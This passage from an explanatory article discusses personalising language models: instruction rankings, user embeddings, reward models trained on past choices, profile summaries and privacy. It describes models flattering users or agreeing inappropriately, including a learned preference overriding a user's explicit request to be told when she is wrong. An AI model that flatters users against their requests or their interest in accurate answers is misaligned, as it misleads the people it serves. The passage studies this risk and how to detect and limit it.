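OpenAI has since revised the document, clarifying in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The October revision reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency, and added material on memory and personalisation (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI updated GPT-6 on its free and cheapest plans to make it flatter users less.

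A ranking like this applies to written instructions. If Mina's prompt says "always agree with me about my health", the model can weigh that line against a rule about honesty, and a reviewer can see what happened. A user embedding or a change in the weights makes some answers more likely without appearing as an instruction, so the ranking doesn't cover it.

Combining the two can therefore produce conflicts in which the language model follows an inferred preference even though the rules rank the user's explicit request higher. Suppose Mina writes "tell me when I'm wrong", but a reward model trained on her past choices favours agreeable answers and takes no account of that request. Training can then undo much of the request's effect, as in the earlier example of her wish for short answers.

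The combination can also make learned preferences easier to control. A summariser trained to predict Mina's choices might write that she prefers answers that confirm her views. Acting on that preference would be unwelcome, but because it is written down, she can delete it and a developer can write a rule against it. POPI's trained summariser wrote that one user's preferred answers might lack "technical accuracy", a danger any reader could have spotted, whereas an embedding could carry the same tendency without anyone noticing. Kirk and colleagues also worry that many personal versions of a model would be hard to inspect, and see promise in combining learned rewards with written rules.

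The profiles in the Meta study, though, raised inappropriate agreement just by describing a person. Such a profile contains no instructions that a ranking of instructions could overrule, so reading it isn't enough, and a developer has to compare the model's answers with and without it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a question calls for factual correction. For the wine question, the system could keep Mina's line about length and drop the note about her belief.

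### Privacy

Every method of personalisation requires a company to hold data about its users, and Mina might not want an employer or insurer to see a note that she drinks to get to sleep. Kirk and colleagues add that a more personal assistant may encourage people to reveal more. They also doubt that users could enforce a legal right to erasure against a model whose workings nobody can read. Mina can ask a company to delete her notes, her embedding and her recorded choices, but if those choices were already used to train the shared weights, deleting the records doesn't remove their influence.
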